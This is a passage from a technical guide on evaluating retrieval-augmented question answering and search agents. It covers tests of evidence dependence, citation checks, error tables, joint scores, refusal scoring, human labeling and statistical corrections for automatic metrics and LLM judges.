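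Newer judges also give unstable scores but more stable rankings. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, used a recent version of Ragas with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the faithfulness scores but not the ranking of the paper's main system designs. On 220 examples, scores from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.1 had a correlation of only 0.44. A faithfulness of 0.90 from one judge is therefore not comparable with 0.90 from another, and an evaluator who changes judges has to rescore the old outputs.

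### Finding out where the answer came from

A model can already have memorized an answer that the scratchpad fully supports. The four models below all answer "1995" when the scratchpad contains passage A, but their answers differ when an evaluator removes all retrieved text, removes only passage A, or changes the year in passage A. In the last two tests, the scratchpad also contains passages that don't give the year.

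| Model | Question alone | Passage A removed | "1995" changed to "1994" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no memory of the year and copies it | I don't know | I don't know | 1994 |
| Remembers the year but follows the passage | 1995 | 1995 | 1994 |
| Remembers the year and ignores the passage | 1995 | 1995 | 1995 |
| Remembers the year but abstains unless a passage gives it | 1995 | I don't know | 1994 |

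One test isn't enough, because a model can remember the year and still follow the passage when the two differ. Changing the passage changes the model's answer, so the passage can influence it. But the model would have answered "1995" even without the passage, so its original answer did not depend on the passage.

### Answering without retrieval

The easiest test is to ask every question again without a scratchpad, keeping the same answer-format instructions. The evaluator then compares the two answers to each question, because improvements and declines can cancel out in the average score.

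Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with its scratchpads and 40 without them, and that it answers 35 correctly both ways. Half of the 70 correct answers needed the scratchpad. With scratchpads, the system also missed five questions that it answered correctly without them. The averages alone would show only a net gain of 30.

A model can answer nearly all the questions in some sets from memory. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions with altered evidence. One part uses grade-school multiple-choice science questions, and GPT-4o got 96.3% of them right without any accompanying text. A correct, supported answer to such a question is almost no evidence that the model used its scratchpad. Questions about events after the model's training are more useful for testing this.

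If the model answers a question correctly without the scratchpad, its answer with the scratchpad doesn't meet the definition of dependence. It may still have taken that answer from the passage, since the test shows only that it didn't need to. If the model fails without the scratchpad, the scratchpad probably made the difference, but a single failure can be bad luck, so asking several times gives a better estimate. The prompt matters too, because a model that remembers the answer may reply "I don't know" if the instructions still tell it to use only the passages.

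### Removing the evidence

Removing only the supporting passages is more specific, because the model still has the rest of its scratchpad. The evaluator needs to remove every passage that supports the answer. If two passages give the year of Jordan's return, deleting only one may not change the answer, even though the model relied on them.

Ming and colleagues had a language model rewrite passages from ten question-answering datasets so that they no longer supported the answer but still contained related details. They told the models they tested to reply "unknown" if the text had no answer. The models' accuracy was 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points lower than with the original passages. Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, fell the most, from 75.8% to 7.4%.

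A model that fails to abstain may be answering from memory or guessing from the details that remain. To tell which, an evaluator can count how often the model repeats its original answer. If it still answers "1995" when no passage gives the year, the answer probably came from memory.

Abstention is also hard to interpret without a control. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* gave models an irrelevant passage and told them to say "I don't know" if it did not contain the answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 abstained 98.4% of the time. But given the same instruction and a passage that did contain the answer, it abstained 47.4% of the time. An evaluator who tested only irrelevant passages would have concluded that GPT-3.5 was good at telling the two kinds of passage apart.

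Deleting a document that an agent has read can change every later search. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, studied this on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with an agent that used a 7-billion-parameter model and searched Wikipedia up to four times per question. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, kept everything before it the same, and let the agent continue from there. After excluding runs that ended in a single turn, they had 23,322 comparisons.

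One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first read a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It then searched for her name and found the party. The first passage doesn't support the final answer on its own, but it supplied the name the agent needed for its search. A support check limited to passages that contain the answer would overlook the first passage.

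The median deletion had no effect on the F1 of the final answer, the quality of the next search or the number of turns. On average, F1 was 0.02 higher after a deletion. Some deletions changed F1 by much more, in both directions. The standard deviation of the change was 0.41, and since F1 can't change by more than 1, at least 17% of the deletions must have changed it.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave each document by itself to a model with no search history and measured whether it improved the answer. The improvement had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the effect of deleting the document from the agent's run. In 35.7% of the observations, which they classified as "bridge" evidence, deleting the document hurt the run even though the document had not helped the other model.

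That percentage is less striking than it looks. The other model averaged an F1 of only 0.017 with a document and 0.012 without one, so nearly every document appeared useless for it. As the paper points out, two unrelated measures with these distributions would put 35.6% of the observations in the same category.

The agent's searches provide the stronger evidence for the explanation. Names that were more common in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. But this doesn't establish that any particular document caused a particular answer.

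Deleting a document may change an answer because the document supplied a fact, or only because the prompt is now shorter. Even with fixed settings, language models don't always produce identical text. An evaluator can measure this variation by rerunning some questions unchanged and others with an irrelevant document removed. If 15% of the answers change in these reruns, a 20% change rate after removing the evidence is only weak evidence that the answers depended on it.

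### Replacing the fact

Changing the fact in the passage tests whether the model follows the text when it conflicts with memory. Ming and colleagues wrote false evidence for wrong answers to the grade-school science questions. In one text, a tree branch floats because wood is magnetic. They prompted the models to use only the text provided and counted the answer it supported as correct.

GPT-4o chose the false answer supported by the text on 47.5% of the questions. Without the text, it had answered 96.3% correctly, so it could have chosen the false answer on at most 3.7%. The text must therefore have changed its answer on at least 44% of the questions. On most of the others, GPT-4o probably relied on its training. People followed the text on 95% of a sample of the questions.

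This doesn't mean that GPT-4o would ignore half of all retrieved passages, because an absurd claim, such as wood being magnetic, is easier to reject than a plausible one, such as "March 1994" for the date of Jordan's return. A test with believable changes is closer to ordinary use, where a retrieved page may contain a misprint or an old figure. Its results are also easier to interpret, because a user may want the model to reject an absurd claim even if that violates the instruction.

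The evaluator has to change the fact wherever it appears, because otherwise the model is given two conflicting answers, which is a different test. Ming and colleagues tested that case separately, instructing models to reply "conflict". Models in the GPT-4 series did so 89% of the time on average, and those in the Phi-3 series did so 6% of the time.

If the model changes its answer to match the altered passage, the passage influenced the new answer. Its original answer could still have come from memory, as the table of four models shows. If the answer stays the same, the model may have either missed the passage or read it and rejected the claim, and the output alone isn't enough to tell which.

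### Testing citations

A citation can misstate the source of an answer even if the answer depends on the scratchpad. Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model cites documents merely because they contain the words of its answer. They used Command R+, a Cohere model that can produce citations, on Natural Questions.

After the model had answered and cited its sources, they took a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document. The phrase had no sentence around it, so it gave the model no new evidence. They then asked the question again. The model used the same phrase in 63–70% of its new answers, and the table shows how often it cited the altered document for that phrase.

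| Document with the added phrase | Cited for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had considered relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

A bare phrase was therefore often enough to make the model cite a document if the rest of it was on topic. This is the same error as matching "1995" in scratchpad B, except that here the model makes it when choosing its sources.

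The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness, but the experiment measures how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also assumes that adding the phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, which Wallat and colleagues acknowledge they could not verify without examining the model's internal states.

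## Reading the two scores together

Tests that remove or alter evidence require running the model again. An evaluator with only the saved outputs and scratchpads can still learn a good deal about where a system goes wrong by checking, for each question, both whether the output is right and whether the reference answer occurs in the scratchpad.

### The four cells

The two results sort the questions into four cells. Each cell has an obvious explanation and some less obvious ones.

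| Reference answer | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the scratchpad | The model read the answer there, or already knew it | The model misread the evidence, the match was accidental, the model gave no answer, or the scorer rejected a correct one |
| Absent from the scratchpad | The model remembered the answer, worked it out or guessed | The search missed the evidence, packing cut it, the evidence uses other words, or the reference is wrong |

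Most questions fall in "present and right" when the system works. The same happens when the search works but the model does not use its scratchpad and has memorized the answers. Running the questions without a scratchpad shows how many of them the model could have answered correctly anyway.

A "present and wrong" result is a reading failure only when the scratchpad supports the correct answer, as when it dates Jordan's return to March 1995 and the model answers 1993. In scratchpad B, "1995" is the year of the Rockets' title, so the model had no evidence of Jordan's return date to misread.

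A correct answer that does not appear in the retrieved evidence suggests that the model answered from memory. In Bala's HotpotQA runs, about one in nine answers was exactly right but absent from the evidence. Calculated answers and yes/no answers often fall into this group too.

"Absent and wrong" suggests that the search failed. But if the reference string is in the retrieved set and not in the scratchpad, the search worked and packing removed the answer. A question can also fall in this category because its reference is wrong. If the dataset listed "1994" for Jordan's return, a model that read scratchpad A and answered "1995" would fail both checks.

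### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two systems answer the same 200 questions, and a person judges the outputs.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Present and right | 105 | 112 |
| Present and wrong | 35 | 48 |
| Absent and right | 12 | 4 |
| Absent and wrong | 48 | 36 |
| All right answers | 117 (58.5%) | 116 (58%) |

The two systems are nearly equal in accuracy, but they tend to fail on different kinds of questions. System 1's scratchpad contains the answer for 70% of the questions, and the model gets 75% of those right. For System 2, the figures are 80% and 70%. Most of System 1's errors (48 of 83) are on questions where the answer is absent from the scratchpad, so its search and packing are the first things to examine. Most of System 2's errors (48 of 84) are on questions where the answer is present, so those 48 outputs are worth reading beside their scratchpads.

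We can also use the table to estimate roughly how much System 1 would gain from improved search. If the answer were in 160 of its 200 scratchpads and its two success rates stayed the same, it would get 0.75 × 160 + 0.20 × 40 = 128 questions right, or 64%. This is probably optimistic, because the questions that its search now misses are likely to be harder than the rest.

For the same reason, the 75% and 70% don't prove that System 2 reads worse. Its 160 questions may include hard ones for which System 1's scratchpad lacked the answer. A fairer comparison uses only the questions for which both scratchpads contain the answer. The five-point gap could also easily be due to chance, since it is about one standard error with 140 and 160 questions. The ten-point gap in how often the answer is present is more than two standard errors.

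### Reading failures that the scorer creates

Suppose the evaluator replaces the human judge with token F1 and counts an output as correct if it scores at least 0.5. Half of System 2's correct answers are full sentences, like the one about Jordan, and fall below the cut-off.

| System 2 | Judged by a person | Token F1 of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Present and right | 112 | 56 |
| Present and wrong | 48 | 104 |
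| Absent and right | 4 | 2 |
| Absent and wrong | 36 | 38 |

The number of scratchpads that contain the answer is still 160, because that check doesn't use the output. Nearly the whole loss therefore looks like a failure to read the evidence. System 2 now appears to fail on 65% of the questions for which it had the answer, when the real figure is 30%. A team that trusted this table might replace the model when asking it for shorter answers would have been enough.

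Exact match has the same effect. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on multi-hop questions and scored the same answers by exact match, F1 and an LLM judge. On 393 two-step questions, GPT-5 scored 48.4% on exact match and averaged 59.0 on F1, while the judge accepted 70.0% of its answers. If the judge was right, exact match rejected correct answers to at least 85 of these questions. The gap between exact match and the judge was 22 points for GPT-5 but 12 for Search-R1, a much smaller model trained to search, so exact match would also have distorted a comparison of the two models.

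Judging correctness by whether the output contains the reference answer avoids this error but can introduce the opposite one. A model that copies several candidate answers from its scratchpad into its output passes whenever the right one is among them, which moves questions from "present and wrong" to "present and right".

### Where search agents fail

An agent often sees a list of search results before it opens any of them, so it can retrieve a document without opening it. Several studies from 2026 therefore sort errors into three stages: the agent never retrieved the evidence, retrieved it but didn't open it, or opened it and still answered wrongly.

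*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) tests six agents with the same search engine on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. This benchmark has a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and people have marked which ones contain the evidence for each question. *Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark with GPT-5.5. Its system splits each question into clues and searches for every clue before the agent starts, and 79 of the final answers were wrong. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* covers errors on collections of PDF files.

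| Study | Evidence never retrieved | Retrieved but not opened | Opened but answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhu, range over six agents | 48–64% | not separated | not separated |
| Hamidi Rad and colleagues | 3.8% | 67.1% | 29.1% |
| *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* | 35.7% (wrong document) | 23.0% (right document, wrong page) | 28.8% |

In the study of PDF files, the remaining 12.6% of errors were refusals or missing answers.

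The difference between the two BrowseComp-Plus results comes partly from the agents and partly from the searches. With a strong agent and a broad first search, the evidence was almost always in the results. But Hamidi Rad and colleagues counted everything the search returned, which can include documents the agent never saw, even as a preview. Their 67.1% therefore includes both documents the agent ignored and documents that never reached its scratchpad.

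Liu and Zhu also found a real pair like Systems 1 and 2. Kimi K2.6 was 69.2% accurate and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 68.6% accurate. Kimi had retrieved a document sufficient for the answer in 52% of its failures, whereas DeepSeek had retrieved no such document in most of its failures. Kimi's failures include unfinished runs, since it gave no final answer to 16.5% of the questions. Among its failures that did end in an answer, only 24.4% lacked a sufficient document.

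On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document containing the answer and others didn't. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. Question difficulty can't explain the gap, since both figures cover the same questions. Differences in agent strength explain part of it. When Liu and Zhu controlled for how much evidence each agent had retrieved, the stronger agents' lead over the weakest one shrank by 56–60% but did not disappear. An agent that already suspects the answer can also search for it by name, so it may sometimes know the answer before it finds the document.

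Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested the later stages by experiment. For each of two agents, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, they took 25 or 26 questions that the agent had previously answered wrongly without evidence, and put an answer-bearing page at the top of the first search results. The agents opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of the runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron, compared with a neutral passage.

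Nemotron still failed in 30 of its 51 runs with the decisive passage, but it rarely misread the passage. In 19 of the failures, it kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no text. In four more, it gave the right answer, but the scorer rejected it because the answer line was in bold. A four-cell table would have put all 30 failures under "present and wrong", although at most seven were wrong answers. The sample is small, and half of the runs included an earlier wrong answer that could have misled the model.

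Retrieving more evidence can also replace one kind of error with another. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, gave an agent a checklist of unanswered sub-questions and tested it on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. Compared with an agent without the checklist, it gave fewer wrong answers attributed to missing evidence (234 instead of 382), but almost as many wrong answers overall (533 instead of 551). Reasoning errors rose from 9% to 26% of failures, and refusals from 7% to 13%.

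Part of that shift comes from how Wei and colleagues labeled the errors. If the new agent checked off a sub-question before finding the passage, they called this a reasoning error. They counted the same mistake as missing evidence for the other agent, which kept no checklist. The drop from 382 to 234 therefore overstates how much more evidence the new agent found.

### Document identifiers and answer strings

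These studies rarely search for the answer string. Liu and Zhu, for example, count the evidence as retrieved if the identifier of a marked document appears in the search results. An identifier can't match by accident, which is a great advantage when an agent runs dozens of searches. However, it doesn't show how much of the document the agent saw. Liu and Zhu's search tool returned at most 512 language-model tokens of each document, so a marked document could appear in the results with the answer cut off.

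Identifiers can also make an error look like misreading when the agent had incomplete evidence. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call an error a "synthesis" failure if the agent had opened at least one marked page. HotpotQA questions need two pages, so an agent that never found the second can still be counted as a synthesis failure. The study also uses exact match to decide which answers are wrong. Its synthesis failures, 48–60% of all HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions, therefore include some incomplete searches and probably some correct answers worded differently from the reference.

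Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *SearchAuditor* how far the two methods can diverge. They examined 1,243 failed runs by eight models and classified 22.8% as runs in which the agent had never retrieved the evidence. The exact answer string occurred in the retrieved text in 25.0% of all failures, so a string check would label the other 75.0% "absent and wrong". The string also occurred in 12.4% of the runs that had never retrieved the evidence.

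An agent can have useful evidence that doesn't contain the answer. For instance, it may have read enough to rule out a wrong candidate, kept that candidate anyway, and never searched for the right one. Mishandled candidates were the most common error in this collection, at 27.2%. The exact shares may not apply to other failures, because Liang and colleagues included only runs where an annotator could identify the decisive mistake from the record.

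If a dataset marks its evidence documents, an evaluator can check both whether the agent retrieved a marked document and whether the retrieved text contains the answer string, then read the cases where the two checks disagree. If the agent retrieved a marked document but the string is missing, often the agent saw only a snippet or the document words the answer differently. If the string appears but the agent retrieved no marked document, either the match is accidental or the text comes from a valid source that the annotators didn't mark.

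The open web has no such marks, so for a test with live web searches, Liu and Zhu had an LLM judge decide whether the facts an agent had gathered were sufficient. By that measure, 68–88% of the errors came from insufficient evidence. These figures depend on the judge, so they aren't directly comparable with the ones based on identifiers.

### Joint scores

A joint score combines the answer and its evidence in one number, so a system can't earn full credit for a right answer with the wrong sources. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, introduced the joint F1 that the dataset's script reports:

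joint F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where joint precision P = answer precision × evidence precision, and joint recall R = answer recall × evidence recall

Suppose the reference is "Ars Nova Theater" and the output is "the Ars Nova Theater in New York". Three of the output's six tokens match, so answer precision is 0.50 and answer recall is 1. The system cites four sentences, including both required ones, so evidence precision is also 0.50 and evidence recall is 1. Joint precision is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, joint recall is 1, and joint F1 is 0.40.

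If the system instead cites one of the two required sentences and nothing else, evidence precision is 1 and evidence recall is 0.50. Joint precision and joint recall are then both 0.50, so joint F1 rises to 0.50 although half of the evidence is missing. *Compiled Memory* (2026) defines "joint F1" differently, as the answer F1 multiplied by the evidence F1, which gives 0.44 in both cases.

Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *KILT*, chose an all-or-nothing rule for their collection of eleven datasets. If the annotation for a question lists R Wikipedia pages, all of them must be among the system's top R results. Otherwise the answer earns nothing:

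KILT exact match = exact match if all R pages are in the top R, and 0 if not

Most questions need one page, and that page must be ranked first. HotpotQA questions need two, so a system that ranks them first and third gets no credit, even if its answer is right. This rule greatly lowered the score of the retrieval-augmented system of Lewis and colleagues.

| Dataset | Exact match | KILT exact match |
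|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.4% | 32.7% |
| TriviaQA | 71.3% | 38.1% |
| HotpotQA | 27.0% | 3.2% |

On HotpotQA, 88% of the answers that passed exact match lost credit. The model may still have had evidence for some of them, because a third-ranked page could have been in its scratchpad.

Joint scores catch a system that answers from memory and returns unrelated pages, but they can't show that the model used the pages it returned. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that the pages could even come from a different system, which would be difficult to detect. Checking whole pages is also lenient, since KILT's rule would accept scratchpad B if it came from the right Wikipedia article on Jordan.

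More often, scoring unfairly penalizes a valid source because the annotators didn't mark it. Natural Questions originally linked each question to one page. When Petroni and colleagues asked people to check more passages, the average rose to 1.57 pages per question, so scoring against the original labels would have penalized many good sources. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) notes that some HotpotQA answers come from article titles, which the annotations never count as evidence.

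People disagree about evidence too. Yang and colleagues compared the original annotations of 1,000 HotpotQA questions with those of at least three other people per question. Joint F1 was 82.6%, but joint exact match, which requires both the answer and the full set of evidence sentences to match another person's, was only 52.3%. A system could therefore fail joint exact match on about half the questions and still be as good as a person.

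A joint score can be higher when retrieval is worse. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a question counts only if the answer is right and the model cites all of the required evidence. All three models scored highest with four retrieved results, although those four contained all the evidence for only 14% of the questions. With more results, the evidence was more often available, but the models were worse at identifying which passages to cite. An evaluator who chose the number of results by joint score would choose four, and the models would then lack some of the required evidence for 86% of the questions.

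*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) allows incomplete annotations to be corrected. LLM judges examine retrieved documents outside the marked set and can accept them as valid, and the benchmark revises its labels when the evidence warrants it. It also scores answer quality and retrieval separately, so an error in one isn't hidden by the other.

### Counting refusals

If the reference is "1995", the outputs "The passages do not say" and "1993" both have a token F1 of 0. This is reasonable if the scratchpad contains the date. If it doesn't, the refusal is the better output, because the user learns that the search failed instead of receiving a false date. SQuAD 2.0 gives credit for abstaining only on questions that the dataset marks as unanswerable, so its scoring rule doesn't help with the question about Jordan, which is answerable even though this scratchpad may not contain the answer.

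The solution is to divide "wrong" into false answers and refusals. Suppose an evaluator does this for Systems 1 and 2.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Present: right | 105 | 112 |
| Present: false answer | 30 | 20 |
| Present: refusal | 5 | 28 |
| Absent: right | 12 | 4 |
| Absent: false answer | 42 | 6 |
| Absent: refusal | 6 | 30 |

The two systems have nearly equal accuracy, but System 1 gives 72 false answers and System 2 gives 26. When System 1 answers, it is right 62% of the time (117 of 189), compared with 82% for System 2 (116 of 142). Of System 2's 48 failures with the answer present, 28 are refusals, so its main problem may be excessive caution rather than misreading.

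A report should therefore give separate refusal rates for scratchpads with and without the answer, because a single rate would not show whether a system refuses when it should. Here System 1 refuses 4% of the time when the answer is present and 10% when it is absent. For System 2, the rates are 18% and 75%, respectively.

Real models differ as much as these invented ones. In another part of their study, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models the text directly, without search tools. The table shows how often each model abstained.

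| Model | Answer string absent, text on a related topic | Answer string present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 57.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 41.8% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Most of the prompts also contained a wrong answer that the model had given earlier, so the rates may differ in ordinary use. Pagadala and colleagues counted runs that broke off or reached their length limit separately from refusals. That distinction is worth keeping because an unfinished run isn't a refusal based on inadequate evidence.

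An evaluator can also create the "absent" condition by removing the supporting passages from the collection, as *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) does. The paper reports the rates of refusals, unsupported wrong answers, and right answers given despite the removal. The last rate corresponds to "absent and right", and a high value means the model can answer many of the questions from memory or from sources that the annotators missed.

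Some evaluations score refusals and wrong answers on one scale. *RAGtifier* (2025) describes the LiveRAG competition as giving 2 points for a correct answer without irrelevant material, 1 for a correct answer with some, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If every correct answer earned 1 point and the other scores stayed the same, System 1 would average (117 − 72) / 200 = 0.23 and System 2 would average (116 − 26) / 200 = 0.45.

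The point values determine when guessing raises a model's expected score. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the model needs more than a 50% chance of being right. With 2 points for a right answer, it needs more than a one-in-three chance. An evaluator should set these values according to how much harm a false answer would do, and publish the separate counts so that readers can apply their own values.

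The string check is only a rough guide to when a model should refuse. Refusing is correct with scratchpad B, even though it contains "1995", but overcautious if the scratchpad gives both dates needed to calculate "17 months". A person or a method such as RINSE should check a sample of the refusals to judge whether the evidence was sufficient.

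## Testing the metrics against human labels and LLM judges

The error rates of an automatic score on one dataset may not hold on another. TREC's 1999 question-answering track limited answers to 250 bytes. *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day* (Breck, Burger and colleagues) scored each answer by the share of the reference's content words it contained. With a cut-off of 25%, this score accepted 93.6% of the answers that NIST's assessors had judged correct and 6.6% of the wrong ones. In the 2023 sample of 1,200 language-model responses, token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 accepted about 39% of the correct answers and 3.8% of the wrong ones. Evaluators can measure both rates on their own data by having people label a sample of outputs.

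### Labeling a sample

1. Run every system on the same questions. For each system, sort the outputs into bands by score, such as 0, above 0 but below 0.5, and 0.5 or more, and draw some at random from each band.
2. Hide the system's name, the score and any LLM judge's verdict from the people who label.
3. Have two people label each output as correct, wrong, a refusal or undecidable. Show them the question and the output, and let them look up the facts.
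4. Have them label support in a separate pass, with the scratchpad in front of them.
5. Measure how often they agree, and have a third person settle the disagreements.
6. For each system, compute s, the share of correct outputs that the metric accepts, and f, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts.
7. Rank the systems by the metric and by the human labels, and compare the rankings.

The passes are separate because a labeler who has just confirmed that Jordan came back in 1995 might mistakenly think scratchpad B gives that date. Comparing a check such as output-in-scratchpad with the support labels gives a second pair of error rates, which show how well the check detects support.

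Labeled outputs sampled from different bands need weights when they represent different numbers of outputs. Suppose the metric accepts 900 of 1,000 outputs, and people label 100 of the accepted outputs and all 100 of the rejected ones. They find 95 of the accepted outputs and 40 of the rejected ones correct. Each labeled output from the accepted group represents nine outputs, so about 855 + 40 = 895 of the 1,000 are correct, and s, the share of correct outputs that the metric accepts, is 855/895, or 96%. Without the weights, s would appear to be 95/135, or 70%.

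Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, scored 998 answers with three LLM judges and a new grader of their own. People then labeled all 167 answers on which the new grader disagreed with at least one judge, plus a weighted random sample of 233 from the rest.

Two people can agree often just because most outputs deserve the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

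kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two annotators in Kamalloo and colleagues' study agreed on 86.4% of the answers. They would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so kappa was 0.73 (the study used a close variant, Fleiss' kappa). If both annotators had called 90% of the answers correct, chance agreement would have been 82%, and the same 86.4% would have given a kappa of 0.24. Most of the disagreements came from ambiguous questions, questions with lists of answers, and questions whose answers change over time. Rewording or removing such questions helps more than asking a third annotator.

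Agreement between labelers also depends on their instructions. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) labeled answers from five systems by whether they agreed with the references, and kept some references they knew to be false. Their kappas were between 0.86 and 1.00. Feng and colleagues drew their 998 answers from the same collection but asked people to check the facts, and kappa was 0.74. They estimated that about 30% of the answers originally labeled wrong were true. Labelers agree more easily when they compare answers with references, but this comparison can't reveal gaps in the references.

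The number of wrong outputs often limits how precisely an evaluator can measure f, the share of wrong outputs that the metric accepts. If people label 200 outputs of a system that is right 80% of the time, only about 40 are wrong. If the metric accepts two of those, the estimate of f is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%.

When a metric is used to rank systems, the realistic target is the level of agreement between two people. Breck and colleagues ranked 41 systems with their own metric, and the result had a Kendall's tau of 0.92 with the official ranking, which three assessors had produced together. Rankings based on a single assessor had an average tau of 0.956. The metric had an advantage because the person who wrote the answer key had seen the competing systems' answers.

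Breck and colleagues also read 72 cases in which their score and the assessor disagreed. The assessor seemed wrong in 7, and 27 were hard to decide. The score was wrong in the other 38, half of which involved numbers. An evaluator who finds such a pattern can fix how the score handles numbers before labeling more answers.

### Correcting for known errors

Suppose a system answers a share p of the questions correctly. The metric accepts a share s of those answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

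observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s = 0.39, f = 0.038 and p = 0.80, the observed rate is 0.312 + 0.008, or 32%. A system that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 32% of the time. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f) = (0.32 − 0.038) / (0.39 − 0.038) = 0.80

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and point out that the uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones overstates any accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. Two systems with accuracies of 40% and 90% would appear to have 54% and 84%, which shrinks the gap between them from 50 points to 30.

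The correction also magnifies chance errors in s, f and the observed rate, because it divides by s − f. The table applies Lee and colleagues' variance formula to a system with 80% accuracy, 1,000 scored outputs and another 200 that people have labeled.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 5.5 points |
| Corrected token F1 (s = 0.39, f = 0.038) | ± 19 points |
| Corrected LLM judge (s = 0.95, f = 0.05) | ± 4.4 points |

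An evaluator using token F1 would do better to report accuracy on the 200 labeled outputs and ignore the other 1,000, because the correction only helps when the metric is accurate. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two responses is better, and none was accurate enough to improve on using the human labels alone.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

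estimate = human accuracy on the sample + λ × (metric's rate on all outputs − metric's rate on the sample)

The weight λ shrinks toward 0 as the metric becomes less informative. For the token F1 in the table, λ is about 0.26. If people accept 80% of the sample, and the F1 pass rate is 35% on the sample but 32% on all outputs, the sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate falls to 79%.

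### When error rates differ between systems

A single measurement of s and f can't be used to correct every system's score if one system writes short answers and another writes long ones. In the example below, both systems are right 80% of the time and have an f of 0.038, but F1 accepts more of the terse system's correct answers.

| | Terse system | Verbose system |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.60 | 0.39 |
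| Observed rate | 49% | 32% |
| Corrected with the system's own s | 80% | 80% |
| Corrected with the average s, 0.495 | 98% | 62% |

The observed rates show a false gap of 17 points, and correcting both systems with the average s widens it to 37.

Fiedler found a real case among biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 12.7 points behind in the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with an s − f of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed Qwen's false lead but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 15 points instead of 4.8.

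An evaluator should therefore measure s − f for each system before comparing them. Applying the same correction to both systems can mislead even when their values of s − f are close. On the math questions, the difference between the two models' values could have been due to chance, and their true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction still produced a gap of 9 points. Changing a system's prompt can also change s, so an evaluator who asks for shorter answers needs new labels.

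### How accurate LLM judges are

LLM judges are the usual replacement for word matching because they can recognize paraphrases. A typical judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's output, and labels the output "correct" or "incorrect".

Early LLM judges were unreliable on long answers. Without examples in its prompt, InstructGPT answered 86 of Kamalloo and colleagues' 301 questions incorrectly, and 47 of those wrong answers contained claims that no source supported. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47 (10% of all 301 answers), and GPT-4 accepted nine (3%). InstructGPT was judging its own answers, but bias toward them probably doesn't fully explain the result, because it underrated the shorter answers it wrote when its prompt included examples.

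Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-3.5. On Natural Questions, it agreed with people on 93.6% of the short answers from FiD, the older retrieval system, but on only 69.5% of Bing Chat's long ones. The reference-in-output check, a simple string search, did better on Bing Chat's answers, agreeing with people on 82.3% of them. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised its agreement on these answers to 80.4%, while asking it to give reasons for its verdict lowered it to 55.6%.

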